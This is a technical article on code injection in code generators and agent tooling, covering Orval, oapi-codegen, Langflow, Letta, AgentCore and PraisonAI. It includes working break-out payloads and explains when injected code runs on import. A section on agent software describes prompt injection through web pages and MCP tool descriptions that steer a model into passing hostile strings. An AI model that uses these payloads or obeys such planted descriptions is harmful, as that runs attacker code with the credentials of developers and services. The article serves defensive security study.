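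A backslash has no special meaning in a comment, so it stops `*/` from ending the comment only if it separates the two characters. Writing `*\/` therefore keeps the comment open, but `\*/` still ends it. Replacing `*/` with `* /` also works, and looks tidier because it leaves no visible backslash.

Orval's developers had met this problem before. NewReleases' *npm orval 6.2.4* (2021) records a fix to the code that writes documentation comments, which had replaced only the first `*/` in a text and now replaced all of them. Part of the project therefore handled `*/` correctly more than four years before the enum descriptions went wrong. Other parts had similar flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-24132* concerns fixed values that Orval wrote unescaped into generated test data. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-71868* (2026) reported default values that could run as code in generated files for zod, a data validation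 library; version 8.21.0 fixed that flaw. Orval inserts outside text in many places, and a correct escape function protects only the code that calls it.

### oapi-codegen: a clean name beside a raw comment

oapi-codegen generates clients and servers from OpenAPI descriptions in Go, a compiled language. Go's comments look like JavaScript's. The language specification, which before80's *词汇元素* reproduces beside a Chinese translation, says that a line comment starts with `//` and stops at the end of the line.

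An OpenAPI file can list several servers with a description of each. For every server, oapi-codegen wrote a constant containing the address and, above it, a comment containing the description. GitLab's *GHSA-rjwr-m7qx-3fjr* (2026) reports that it copied line breaks in the description into the comment unchanged. Suppose a description consists of `Hotel search`, a line break and a Go declaration. With a shortened name for the constant, the result looks like this:

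```go
// ServerUrlHotels defines the Server URL for Hotel search
var _, _ = fmt.Println(42)
const ServerUrlHotels = "https://hotels.example"
```

The middle line is code, written as a variable declaration because Go allows only declarations at the top level of a file. A bare call to `fmt.Println` would not compile there. The underscores take the place of variable names, and Go has to call the function to get the values.

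In Go, injected code also can't normally use the `fmt` package unless the file already imports it, because imports belong at the top, above the point where the injected text lands. oapi-codegen removed this obstacle by passing its output through goimports, a tool that tidies Go code and adds missing imports, including the one the injected code needed.

TuxCare's *GHSA-rjwr-m7qx-3fjr* shows that the generator also used the description to build the constant's name, and removed from the name everything that Go doesn't allow there. But it put the original text in the comment on the line above. Despite its name, the later function `SanitizeCode` removed only byte-order marks, invisible characters that some programs put at the start of a file.

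GitLab's entry is dated 17 July 2026 and lists every version before 2.7.1 as affected. In the advisory, the maintainers say that an attack requires someone to miss the injected code in review and then call it, though they concede that importing the package could be enough. They recommend keeping generated code in version control and reading the changes before running anything. A reviewer would have a good chance of noticing this injection, because the cleaned-up letters of the injected code also end up in the constant's name, which is 70 characters long in the advisory's example. Review doesn't protect a project whose build system regenerates the client and compiles it immediately.

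GitLab's entry rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, which amounts to a severity score of zero, although the advisory describes arbitrary code running on developers' machines and build servers. Tools that sort warnings by score could list this one last, where developers could easily miss it.

### Contexts in Python, JavaScript and Go

Python, Go and JavaScript end line comments at different characters. Python ends a comment at LF, CR or CR LF, and Go only at LF. Under TC39's grammar, JavaScript ends one at LF, CR or either of two rare Unicode characters, the line separator (U+2028) and the paragraph separator (U+2029). A filter that removes only LF and CR from the text of a `//` comment is therefore enough for Go, but in JavaScript U+2028 or U+2029 can still end the comment, and both are hard to see in many editors.

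U+2028 and U+2029 are now harmless inside a quoted JavaScript string, but they were errors until Ecma International's *ECMA-262* (2019), the tenth edition of the standard, allowed them. Template literals accept all four line endings (LF, CR, U+2028 and U+2029), although JavaScript converts a CR, or a CR followed by an LF, to a single LF.

Block comments can contain line breaks without ending, but a line break can still change the program around them. A generator might write this:

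```javascript
return /* Price per night */ price;
```

If a comment after `return` contains a line break, JavaScript treats the whole comment as a line break and inserts a semicolon after `return`, so the function returns nothing. No injected code runs, but whoever wrote the comment has changed the result. Go also treats a comment containing a line break as a line break, so code generators for both languages need to remove line breaks from untrusted comment text in the middle of a statement.

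Unlike JavaScript's template literals, Go's backtick strings have no placeholders, so `${` is harmless in them. Programming.Guide's *Go* explains that they can contain line breaks and give backslashes no special meaning. Without an escape character, they can't contain a backtick, so an encoder has to use a double-quoted string for text that includes one. Some JavaScript escapes are invalid in Go's double-quoted strings. For example, Go rejects `\$`, which JavaScript accepts.

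In the table below, "replace" means the context has no escape for the character, so the encoder must remove it or substitute something else.

| Context | What ends it | What must be encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Python string in single or double quotes | The same quote, unescaped | Backslash, that quote, LF, CR |
| Python triple-quoted string | Three of the opening quotes in a row, unescaped | Backslash, that quote; CR, to keep the value unchanged |
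| Python f-string | The same as without the `f`; a single `{` starts an expression | The same as without the `f`; also double every `{` and `}` |
| Python comment | LF, CR or CR LF | Replace LF and CR |
| JavaScript string in single or double quotes | The same quote, unescaped | Backslash, that quote, LF, CR; U+2028 and U+2029 for engines that predate the 2019 standard |
| JavaScript template literal | An unescaped backtick; `${` starts an expression | Backslash, backtick, dollar sign; CR, to keep the value unchanged |
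| JavaScript `//` comment | LF, CR, U+2028 or U+2029 | Replace all four |
| JavaScript `/* */` comment | The first `*/` | Break up every `*/`, including one split across two values; replace all four line endings if the comment is inside a statement |
| Go string in double quotes | An unescaped double quote | Backslash, double quote, LF |
| Go string in backticks | The next backtick | A backtick has no encoding here; use double quotes |
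| Go `//` comment | LF | Replace LF |
| Go `/* */` comment | The first `*/` | Break up every `*/`, including one split across two values; replace LF if the comment is inside a statement |

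## When an injected statement runs

After a break-out, the attacker's code does nothing until the program reaches it, so when it runs depends on where it landed in the file. A statement at the top level of a generated module runs as soon as another program imports the module, while one inside a method may never run.

### What Python runs on import

The Python documentation's *The import system* explains that the first import of a module finds the file, creates a module object and then executes the file's code to fill that object. Python executes the file's statements from top to bottom, including function and class definitions. *Compound statements*, in the same documentation, explains that executing a `def` creates the function but doesn't run its body until the function is called, whereas executing a `class` runs the class body immediately. Python also evaluates decorators (expressions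 after an `@` sign that modify the function below them) and default argument values when it defines the function.

The module below, `hotels.py`, has a `print` in each of these positions:

```python
print("first line")

def keep(function):
    return function

@(print("decorator") or keep)
def search(city: print("annotation") = print("default value")):
    print("function body")

class Hotel:
    print("class body")

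    def book(self, nights=print("method default")):
        print("method body")

print("last line")
```

A decorator has to be something Python can call. `print` returns `None`, so `or keep` supplies a function that changes nothing. In Python 3.14, `import hotels` produces this output:

```text
first line
decorator
default value
class body
method default
last line
```

Six of the nine `print` calls have run, although nothing has called `search` or created a `Hotel`. The `print` calls in the two bodies run only when a program calls `search` or `book`. Those in the default values don't run again at that point, because Python evaluates default values once and reuses the result.

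Importing one file can also run others. To import `parent.one`, Python first executes the `__init__.py` file of the package `parent`. In a generated client, this file often imports every model, so a program that needs only one harmless model also runs any code injected into the others.

Importing a module a second time in the same process normally doesn't run its code again, because Python caches the loaded module. But if the module raises an error while loading, Python removes it from the cache, and the next import runs everything above the error again. Catching the error doesn't stop an injected statement above it, because that statement has already run.

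### Annotations

The `print` in the annotation produces no output because of a recent change in Python. In Python 3.13 and earlier, `annotation` appears after `default value`. This order is easy to get wrong. In the mailing-list thread *type hinting backward compatibility with python 3.0 to 3.4*, a contributor predicted the reverse for a similar example before running it.

Python 3.14, released on 7 October 2025, stores annotations in special functions and evaluates them only when necessary, according to the Python documentation's *What’s new in Python 3.14*. Older versions can postpone evaluation with the line `from __future__ import annotations`, which makes Python store each annotation as a string. The `print` does not run in either case.

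Postponed evaluation is a poor defence against injection, because generated data models often use libraries that read annotations during import, such as the standard library's `dataclasses` and the data validation library Pydantic. Pydantic evaluates even the string form to determine a field's type. Postponement also applies only to the annotation itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3562* (2026) describes a schema field, `x-python-type`, whose text could end the annotation with a semicolon and add a statement that ran on import despite the `__future__` line.

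### Inspecting a file without running it

Opening a Python file as text doesn't run its code, and neither does parsing it with `ast.parse`. The Python documentation's *ast* describes `ast.parse` as a helper for getting a syntax tree, which a program can also get by passing a flag to the built-in function `compile`. Without that flag, `compile` turns source into a code object without running it. Real Python's *compile()* gives the example of a call to `print` that displays a greeting. Compiling the call produces no output, and the greeting appears only when the code object is passed to `exec`. The command `python -m py_compile hotels.py` compiles the file without running it, so it is a safe way to check a generated file's syntax.

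Some operations that look like inspection import code, which runs it. Calling `importlib.import_module` to see whether a module loads runs the module. `importlib.util.find_spec("hotels.models")` only looks for a module, but it first imports the parent package `hotels` to find out where to look. Python's `help("hotels")` imports the module to describe it.

### Langflow: running definitions to check them

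Executing a function definition can run code, even though the body doesn't run until the function is called. Langflow, an open source application for building AI agents in a visual editor, executed definitions to validate them, which let strangers run code on the servers that hosted it (CVE-2025-3248).

Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, describes how he found it for the security company Horizon3. Langflow had a web address, `/api/v1/validate/code`, that accepted Python source without asking for a login. The server parsed the source and picked out import statements and function definitions. It tried each import, then compiled and executed each definition. This simplified version handles only the definitions:

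```python
import ast

def check_functions(source):
    for node in ast.parse(source).body:
        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef):
            definition = ast.Module(body=[node], type_ignores=[])
            exec(compile(definition, "<check>", "exec"), {})
```

Suppose it receives this source:

```python
print("ignored")

def search(city=print("hello")):
    pass
```

The first line isn't a function definition, so the checker skips it. The default value is part of the function definition in the syntax tree, so the checker executes it, which prints `hello`.

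Sunkavally put his code in a decorator. After the flaw became public, another researcher put code in a default value, so a fix that removed only decorators would have failed. In the Python versions of the time, annotations would have been a third place to try. A tool that only has to check syntax can stop after `compile`, but it would then miss errors that appear only when an expression is evaluated, such as a default value that uses an undefined name.

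The import check also ran code, but to exploit it, an attacker would have needed to put a Python file in a directory where the server looks for modules. Sunkavally found no way to do that.

Langflow 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, required a login to reach the address. Sunkavally notes that logged-in users could still exploit the flaw, though they would gain little because Langflow lets them run Python anyway. GCVE's *GHSA-rvqx-wpfh-mfx7* (2025) classifies the flaw as code injection, while OSV's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) classifies it as missing authentication, which fits the repair better. OSV's record gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

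A third party published an exploit two days after the CVE record appeared. Sunkavally, citing the internet-scanning service Censys, reports that more than 500 Langflow servers were exposed at the time. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU108680 Code Injection in Langflow* (2025) lists the flaw as exploited in real attacks.

### datamodel-code-generator: a quote inside a decorator

In Langflow, the attacker sent a whole function. datamodel-code-generator had a flaw, CVE-2026-54656, that let a spliced string reach a decorator. When the tool generates Pydantic models, a developer can name functions that should check particular fields. These settings go in the file of extra template data, and the generator writes a decorator from each entry:

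```python
@field_validator('stars', mode='after')
```

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3559* (2026) shows that the generator put single quotes around the field name and the mode without escaping either. If the field name is `stars', print('hello'), '`, the line becomes:

```python
@field_validator('stars', print('hello'), '', mode='after')
```

The injected text adds another argument to the decorator, not a new statement. The decorator sits inside a class body, so Python evaluates it on import. Python evaluates the arguments before calling `field_validator`, so it prints `hello` even if Pydantic then rejects them.

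The same settings could also put code at the top level. The generator used the path of the checking function to write an import line, so a semicolon in the path started a new statement. Version 0.60.2 fixed both problems, which went back to version 0.52.1. NewReleases' *github koxudaxi/datamodel-code-generator 0.60.2* lists four code injection fixes in that release. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55415* reports that import lines were still vulnerable in versions up to 0.63.0, because a line break in other schema fields could put a statement at the top level.

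In the earlier flaw, a carriage return ended a comment, and GitLab says the text after it could become a statement in the class body. That statement would run on import, just as the decorator does. The advisory in OSV's record, which compares the two flaws, therefore seems too mild in calling the earlier one a mere leak into documentation.

Another of the four flaws involved `default_factory`, a setting that the generator copied from the schema as raw Python. The setting holds a function that a library calls whenever a new object needs a default value. With `default_factory=list`, Python looks up `list` on import and the library calls it later. With `default_factory=print("hello")`, Python prints on import, because it has to evaluate the expression to find out which function to store.

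Fluid Attacks' *Server side template injection In datamodel-code-generator* includes tests of one such schema with several output types. Importing the generated code ran the injected code for Pydantic models, dataclasses and msgspec structures, but not for `TypedDict`. That output has no place for a default factory, so the generator dropped the value. A developer who tests only `TypedDict` output would find nothing wrong with the schema.

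### The same positions in JavaScript

JavaScript also runs a module's top level on import and leaves function bodies for later, but it treats fields and default values differently from Python:

```javascript
console.log("first line");

class Hotel {
  static count = console.log("static field");
  stars = console.log("instance field");

  constructor() {
    console.log("constructor");
  }

  book(nights = console.log("default value")) {
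    console.log("method body");
  }
}

console.log("last line");
```

Importing this module prints `first line`, `static field` and `last line`. A static field belongs to the class itself, so JavaScript computes it when it defines the class. Each `new Hotel()` prints `instance field`, then `constructor`. Calling `book()` on the new object prints `default value` and `method body`. Unlike Python, JavaScript evaluates a default value on every call that leaves out the argument.

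The flaws in swagger-typescript-api let injected code run at different times, depending on where it is injected. Code injected through an enum value runs on import. Code injected through a server address runs when the program creates a client, or on import if the attacker adds a static field. Code injected through a path runs only when the program calls the method generated for that path.

In JavaScript, a check at the top of the importing file runs too late to stop a statement injected into the imported module. JavaScript runs a module loaded with the standard `import` declaration before any statement in the importing file, wherever the declaration appears. In Python, statements above the `import` line run first.

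### Tools that import generated files

An attacker doesn't need the finished application to run, because many development tools import a project's code as part of their normal work.

| Tool | What it imports | When |
|---|---|---|
| pytest | Test files, and through them the modules they test | While collecting tests, even with `--collect-only` |
| pytest with `--doctest-modules` | Every Python file in the directories it searches | While collecting tests |
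| `unittest` discovery | Test files and the modules they import | Before running any test |
| Jest and Vitest (JavaScript) | Each test file and the modules it imports | Before running the tests in that file |
| Sphinx with `autodoc` | Each module it documents | While building the documentation |
| Uvicorn with `--reload`, Flask in debug mode, Django's `runserver` | The application and the modules it imports | At startup and after each automatic restart |
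| mypy and Pyright | None of the project's modules; they read the source | |

The test runner pytest imports a test file to find out which tests it contains, a step called "collecting". If the file imports a client that contains an injected statement, listing the tests without running them is enough to run that statement. Some editors collect tests automatically when a developer opens a project or saves a file.

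Development servers are risky because they watch for file changes. If a running server's application imports the generated client, regenerating the client can trigger a restart that imports the new version within seconds, possibly before the developer has opened the file.

Whether a documentation build can run an injected statement depends on the tool. Sphinx's `autodoc` extension imports modules to read their docstrings, but `sphinx-autoapi` parses the source instead, which makes it the better choice for code that nobody has reviewed. Type checkers such as mypy are also a better choice for such code than tools that import it.

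### Does code review prevent this?

These generators only write files, so a developer could read the generated code before anything imports it. oapi-codegen's maintainers recommend this, and in principle it works for every flaw described here.

A reviewer would have to spot a very small piece of injected code. In the decorator example, it is an extra argument on a line that should have arguments. For `x-python-type`, OSV's advisory describes a single indented line in otherwise clean code. A large API description can also produce hundreds of files, and GitHub by default collapses changes to files that a project marks as generated.

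Timing is a bigger problem because many projects run their tests automatically when someone proposes a change, usually before a reviewer has looked at it. The routes that OSV lists for the decorator flaw include proposed changes to a template data file that a build rule or a pre-commit hook (a script that runs before a developer saves a change to version control) passes to the generator. The reviewer sees a change to a JSON file. If the project doesn't keep generated code in version control, the proposed change contains no Python to read, and a reviewer who downloads it and runs the tests also runs the injected code.

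According to Mondoo's *Code Generation Literal Injection in Kiota Python Generator*, affected environments include those that import generated modules before manual review and build systems that regenerate clients from a remote address. In such build systems, the attacker can change the API description between two builds without anyone changing the project, so an earlier review does not cover the code that the next build will run.

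Review works only if the automation waits for it. A project can generate the client in a separate job without access to passwords, check the syntax with `py_compile`, and start the tests only after someone has approved the generated files. Someone has to approve the files again each time they are regenerated.

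## How untrusted text reaches code templates in agent software

The text that fills a code template in agent software can come from the model, another user of the same system, or an outside party such as the publisher of a web service. The source of the text determines what an attacker must control beforehand and whose files and passwords the injected code can reach.

### Text from the model

To inject code through a tool argument, an attacker has to control something the model reads, such as a web page. That text also has to get the model to pass on a string with its quotation marks intact. This route is less reliable than the others because the model may refuse or clean up the string. When the attack works, the code runs with the privileges of the scaffolding. On a laptop, those are usually the user's own, while on a server they belong to a service account that may handle many customers'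 data.

Some scaffolding evaluates an argument immediately, as Microsoft's agent framework Semantic Kernel did. Letta, an open source framework for agents that keep a memory between conversations, had a flaw of this kind in versions up to 0.4.1. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-6101*, the name and arguments of a function call could reach `eval`. OSV's *CVE-2026-4965* attributes a flaw in version 0.16.4 to an incomplete fix of the earlier one. The later `eval` is in a different function, `resolve_type`, and a different file, which suggests that the fix changed one call and left another in place. The two records give severities of 2.0 and 5.5 out of 10, and both assume a low impact, which seems too mild for flaws that can allow Python to run inside the agent's own process.

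Other scaffolding writes a script for each tool call and runs it in a separate process, often called a sandbox. The script contains the tool's source, a line for each argument and a call to the tool:

```python
script = tool_source + f'\ncity = "{city}"\nprint(search(city))\n'
```

If `city` is `Paris"; print("hello") #`, the script prints `hello` before it searches for anything. The injected code gets only the sandbox's privileges, so the damage depends on how strict the sandbox is. In *CVE-2025-51482 Letta AI 组件代码注入导致RCE*, symya reproduces Letta code that generates such a script, saves it to a temporary file and runs it, either directly or in a Python virtual environment. A virtual environment isolates installed packages but doesn't restrict privileges, so the script can read whatever the user who started Letta can read.

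The flaw in symya's title, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-51482* (2025), meant that an attacker could send harmful tool source to `/v1/tools/run`, a web address in Letta 0.7.12. Letta expects code there, so the attacker does not need to break out of a string. The case therefore confirms that Letta generates scripts, but not that an argument could escape its quotes in one.

Some agents also let the model write new tools and save them for later. The tool's source is meant to run as code, but its name and description are meant to be data, and the scaffolding may insert them into a docstring or a list of available tools. Code injected this way would run whenever a later session loads the tool, perhaps for a different user, and long after the malicious web page it came from has left the model's context.

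There is little documentation of this route. A related flaw was found in PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents. OSV's *GHSA-hwg5-x759-7wjg* (2026) reports that the function `create_agent_centric_tools` supplied tools that render templates, and that unescaped user input in an agent's instructions could run code through them. The input did not need to close a string first, because template engines evaluate the expressions they find in a template, much as Python evaluates the expressions inside an f-string's braces. OSV scores the flaw 8.8.

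### AgentCore: an instruction from a colleague

Settings in a shared account are less exposed than a web page because only colleagues can write them, but a colleague with permission to edit an agent's settings doesn't necessarily have permission to run programs on a developer's laptop. AWS's security bulletin *Code Injection via Improper Triple-Quote Escaping in AgentCore CLI Bedrock Agent Import* (8 June 2026) describes a flaw that let people who could edit the settings run programs there anyway.

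The AgentCore CLI is a command-line tool for managing agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform. Its command `agentcore add agent --type import` takes an existing Bedrock agent and generates a Python file, `main.py`. The agent may be a supervisor, which works with other agents called collaborators. Each link between a supervisor and a collaborator has a text field, `collaborationInstruction`. The import command fetched this text and placed it in a triple-quoted string, but escaped it as if for a single-quoted string.

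In simplified Python, which is not AgentCore's actual code, the mistake looks like this:

```python
safe = instruction.replace("'", "\\'")
source = f'INSTRUCTION = """{safe}"""\n'
```

Ordinary text doesn't reveal the problem. In `Ask for the hotel's address`, the apostrophe gains a backslash, which Python removes again when it reads the string. The text below contains no apostrophe, so the replacement leaves it alone:

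```text
Compares prices."""; print("hello") #
```

The generated file then contains an extra statement:

```python
INSTRUCTION = """Compares prices."""; print("hello") #"""
```

To plant such text, an attacker needed to be a user in the same AWS account with the `bedrock:AssociateAgentCollaborator` permission, which lets a user link a collaborator to a supervisor. The attacker then had to wait for a developer to import that supervisor and run the generated code.

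The injected code could run in two places. The command `agentcore dev` runs the agent on the developer's machine, where the code has the developer's local AWS credentials, according to Corgea's *AgentCore CLI Bedrock Agent Import Vulnerable to Code Injection*, a copy of AWS's advisory. After `agentcore deploy`, the command `agentcore invoke` runs the agent in AWS's environment, where the code has the permissions of the agent's execution role, the identity the agent uses to access other AWS services. OSV's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8, on the basis that the attacker needs only low privileges but another user has to take part.

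The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.14.1 and preview versions 0.3.0-preview.7.0 to 1.0.0-preview.8. AWS fixed it in 0.14.2 and 1.0.0-preview.9. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-11393* reports that the fix puts a backslash before each quote in a run of three. Existing backslashes need doubling too, as in any triple-quoted string.

As with Kiota, upgrading the tool does not repair the files it has already written. The injected statement remains in `main.py`, and if the agent has been deployed, another copy on AWS runs at every invocation. AWS therefore tells developers to upgrade, remove the affected agent from the project, import it again and redeploy it. A developer who finds injected code should also replace any credentials it may have copied.

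For developers who can't upgrade immediately, AWS suggests searching `main.py` for triple quotes inside the instructions and escaping them by hand. This is hard because the template's own delimiters look the same as triple quotes inserted by an attacker. Comparing the file with the instruction stored in Bedrock is probably the only dependable way to tell them apart.

### PraisonAI: settings in a project file

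PraisonAI had a similar problem with settings distributed with a project. It can generate the Python source of a web server for a set of agents, using some values from `agents.yaml`. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-61433*, the generator copied the server's host setting into the source without encoding it as a literal. A host is normally something like `127.0.0.1`, so a developer can easily forget that the field accepts any text.

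The attacker writes or alters the project's settings file. When an operator deploys the project, the injected code runs with the operator's privileges. A second setting, `agents_file`, was open to the same attack. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-61444* (2026), PraisonAI inserted this setting into an f-string template and started the generated server with `subprocess.Popen`, a Python call that launches another program. When one tool both generates the source and starts it, a reviewer has little chance to read the file before it runs.

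Version 4.6.78 fixed both problems. The severity scores in the two records are based on different attackers. The record for `agents_file` gives 9.4 out of 10, based on a network attack by someone who already has high privileges. OSV's *CVE-2026-61433* (2026), which covers both settings, gives 8.5, based on a local attack by someone who has no privileges and needs a user to take some action. The second description fits a malicious project better, since the project's author needs no access to the operator's system.

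### Orval: API summaries in MCP servers

An outsider can get text into a code template by publishing an API description that somebody feeds to a generator, or by changing one that a build system downloads. Neither method requires an account on the victim's system or any influence over a model.

In MCP, the protocol agents use to reach tools, a server lists its tools and an agent calls them. Beretta, Carlock and Pease show a tool definition in a Python MCP server that takes the tool's name from a function name, its description from the docstring and its input schema from the parameters. Orval, the TypeScript generator, can write an MCP server from an OpenAPI description so that an agent can use an existing web service. It copies each operation's summary into the server's source code.

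Before version 7.18.0, Orval placed the summary between single quotes without escaping it. OSV's *GHSA-mwr6-3gp8-9jmj* (2026), published in January, scores the flaw, CVE-2026-22785, at 9.3. Suppose an API description contains this summary:

```text
Finds hotels.' + console.log(42) + '
```

A simplified version of the generated server registers the tool like this:

```typescript
server.tool(
  'findHotels',
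  'Finds hotels.' + console.log(42) + '',
  findHotelsHandler
);
```

JavaScript evaluates the arguments before it calls `server.tool`, so the injected code prints 42 while the server registers its tools, normally at startup, even if no agent ever calls the tool. The code runs with the privileges of the server process, which may also hold the credentials for the web service.

CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-22785* (2026) shows the lines that the fix changed. The fix passes the summary and the operation's name through `jsStringEscape`, which is right for the two quoted strings. It also applies this function to the handler's name on the last line, which is unquoted. Escaping quotes can't stop text from breaking out of an unquoted JavaScript name, so that line is safe only if an earlier step limits the name to valid characters.

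The summary also serves as the tool's description for the model. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that an MCP client adds the full tool descriptions to the model's context as soon as it connects to a server. In its example, a description contains an instruction to consult the tool before answering anything, supposedly for legal compliance. Correct escaping would make such a description safe to include in the source code, but the model would still receive it unchanged. The same field can therefore carry both code injection and prompt injection, and escaping stops only the code injection.

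Orval's other generators accepted text from the same source. OSV's *CVE-2026-62681* (2026), *CVE-2026-71866* (2026) and *CVE-2026-71867* (2026) appeared on 19 August 2026, the same day as its entry for the flaw in default values, CVE-2026-71868. Orval 8.21.0 fixed all four flaws.

| Flaw | Text from the API description | Where Orval wrote it | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-62681 | Path | Template literal for a request address | When a program calls the generated function |
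| CVE-2026-71866 | Property name | Double-quoted key in a zod schema | On import |
| CVE-2026-71867 | Property name | Single-quoted key in a function that makes test data | When a test or a simulated server calls the function |
| CVE-2026-71868 | Default value of an enum | Template literal at the top level of a zod file | On import |

The same property name appeared between double quotes in one file and single quotes in another, so escaping only one kind of quote would have left the other file vulnerable. New code in version 8.19.0 introduced the double-quote flaw, well after the project had fixed the same mistake elsewhere in January and February.

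### Wrappers written from tool schemas

An agent's scaffolding can have the same problem when it reads tool definitions from somebody else's MCP server. If the model is to use the tools by writing Python, the scaffolding needs a Python function for each tool, and it may generate those functions from the definitions:

```python
def write_wrapper(name, description):
    return (
        f'def {name}(**arguments):\n'
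        f'    """{description}"""\n'
        f'    return call_tool("{name}", arguments)\n'
    )
```

The description could break out of the docstring in the usual way. The name is easier to overlook. Suppose the server calls its tool `search(city=print('hello'), **arguments): #`. The wrapper becomes:

```python
def search(city=print('hello'), **arguments): #(**arguments):
    """Finds hotels."""
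    return call_tool("search(city=print('hello'), **arguments): #", arguments)
```

This is valid Python, and the default value prints `hello` on import. The name contains no double quote, backslash or line break, so an encoder for double-quoted strings would return it unchanged. The generator has to reject any name that isn't a plain Python identifier.

The attacker here is whoever runs the MCP server, and the injected code runs with the privileges of the process that imports the wrappers. This can give the attacker much more access, because a remote tool server normally receives only the arguments an agent sends it, while code in a wrapper runs on the agent's side of the connection. The example is hypothetical, and there is much less published evidence for this route than for API descriptions.

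### Swagger Codegen and openapi-python-client

Text from outside sources has been a known route into code templates for at least ten years. *R7-2016-06* (2016), from the security company Rapid7, reports that its employee Scott Davis found injection flaws in Swagger Codegen, a program that generated clients and servers from API descriptions. He tested its JavaScript, HTML, PHP, Ruby and Java clients and gave an injection example for each. The flaws are listed as CVE-2016-5641.

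Rapid7 described two kinds of victim. The first was a developer, who would run the attacker's code on their own machine after generating a client from a hostile API description. The second was a website that accepted API descriptions, generated servers or tests from them, and ran those on its own computers. An attacker could upload a hostile description to such a site and run code with the site's privileges without needing anyone else to act.

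Rapid7 advised code generators to escape each value according to where it appears in the generated code. In Swagger Codegen's templates, triple braces inserted text unchanged, while double braces escaped it first. Rapid7 preferred double braces but warned that they would not protect comments or text placed directly in code. Their escaping was also designed for HTML, so it turned a double quote into `&quot;`. This prevented the quote from ending a string early, but it changed the string's value.

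Swagger (2016) responded six days after the disclosure. Its team had merged a fix from Davis but considered an attack very unlikely, because a generated server still needs hand-written logic and its developer would look at the code before running it. This reasoning was fair for a half-finished server, but it doesn't apply to an MCP server generated by Orval, which can be ready to run without any hand-written logic.

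In August 2020, openapi-python-client, which generates Python clients, had the same kind of flaw. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9X4C-63PF-525F* (2020), a malicious OpenAPI document could put arbitrary Python into the client, and version 0.5.3 would contain the fix. The advisory scored the flaw 8.0 and suggested inspecting either the document before generating the client or the code before running it. NVD's *CVE-2020-15142* (2020) classifies the flaw as code injection.

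### What audits of agent software have counted

Individual cases can't show how common break-outs are, but Zhang and colleagues offer some numbers from an audit of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They collected all 602 security advisories the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They kept the 446 for which they could recover the fix and had JavaScript or TypeScript source to scan.

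The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. Path traversal, in which a file path leads outside its permitted folder, had 31, and injection into shell commands had 30. The paper doesn't list code injection among the most common classes. This is only weak evidence that code injection is rare, because the list also leaves out access control failures, which have 21 advisories in another table. In addition, advisories record only the flaws that somebody found and reported.

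The researchers then wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, two tools that search source code for risky patterns. They tested the rules on 217 advisories they had not used when writing them. Semgrep detected 21.7% of these advisories with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new rules. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was lenient, because a warning anywhere in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection, even if it concerned something else.

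On the full OpenClaw code of June 2026, the two tools produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only six of the 50 matched the pattern the rule was meant to detect. They sampled across rules, not in proportion to the number of warnings, so this 12% rate can't be applied directly to all the warnings.

The audit may also miss flaws like AgentCore's, because its rules for tool execution cover shell commands, environment variables and SSH connections. A generator that only writes a Python file may contain none of these. To find such a generator, an auditor would have to search for code that joins text and saves the result as source code.

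Academic work on agents has paid little attention to this area. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds covered attacks on a model's input, such as prompt injection, and only four (4.7%) covered the group that includes tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. These are counts of papers, so they don't measure how common the flaws are. The search terms included "prompt injection" by name, which may have skewed the counts. The search also required words related to agents, so it would probably have missed research on API client generators, where most of the documented break-outs occurred.

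## What counts as code injection and what does not

Buro and Mastroeni, in *Abstract Code Injection*, quote a common description of injection, in which a program sends data from a user to an interpreter as part of a command or query. This is too broad, because it also covers an ordinary hotel search that puts the word `Paris` into a query. Two papers on database queries give exact definitions that also work for generated Python, though the definitions classify some inputs differently.

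### Two formal definitions

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006) gives what Su and Wassermann describe as the first formal definition of these attacks. They model a web application as a program that joins fixed strings and user input into a query. A parser turns the query into a syntax tree, in which each node covers a stretch of the text. An input is acceptable if one node covers exactly that input and the developer permits nodes of that kind. The query is an attack if it parses and at least one input fails this test. A query that doesn't parse is not an attack, because the database would reject it.

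In one of their examples, a web page looks up a customer's credit cards by type. The types are numbers, so the query has no quotation marks around the input, and escaping quotes doesn't prevent an attack. If the input is `2`, one parse-tree node covers only the input. If it is `2 OR 1=1`, the query returns every card number in the database. The `2` now belongs to one condition and `1=1` is another, so any node that covers the whole input also covers some of the developer's text.

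Su and Wassermann's checker, SQLCheck, marks where each input starts and ends in a query. It then parses the query with a grammar that allows the marks only around permitted nodes. They tested it on five web applications, each in a PHP and a JSP version. In each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries. The attacks came from another research group's collection and were not designed to defeat SQLCheck.

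In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti objected that an input such as a function call can fill a whole node and still be code. Their definition relies on closed values, which are expressions with nothing left to compute and no variables to look up, such as `4` or `"Paris"`. Any character that isn't part of a closed value is code. Code injection occurs when a program copies untrusted characters into its output and at least one of them is code.

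A short Python expression shows where the definitions differ. Suppose a hotel search builds a filter from a value that the model supplies, then evaluates it for each hotel with `stars` set to that hotel's rating:

```python
expression = f"stars == {value}"
```

Su and Wassermann's result depends on which nodes the developer permits. The table uses the policy from their tests, which permitted literals, names and arithmetic.

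| `value` | Su and Wassermann | Ray and Ligatti |
|---|---|---|
| `4` | Acceptable | No injection |
| `4 or True` | Attack, because no single node covers it | Injection, because `or` is code |
| `print("hello")` | Attack, because the policy doesn't permit function calls | Injection, because a function call is code |
| `stars` | Acceptable | Injection, because a variable is code |
| `2 + 2` | Acceptable | Injection, because `+` is code |

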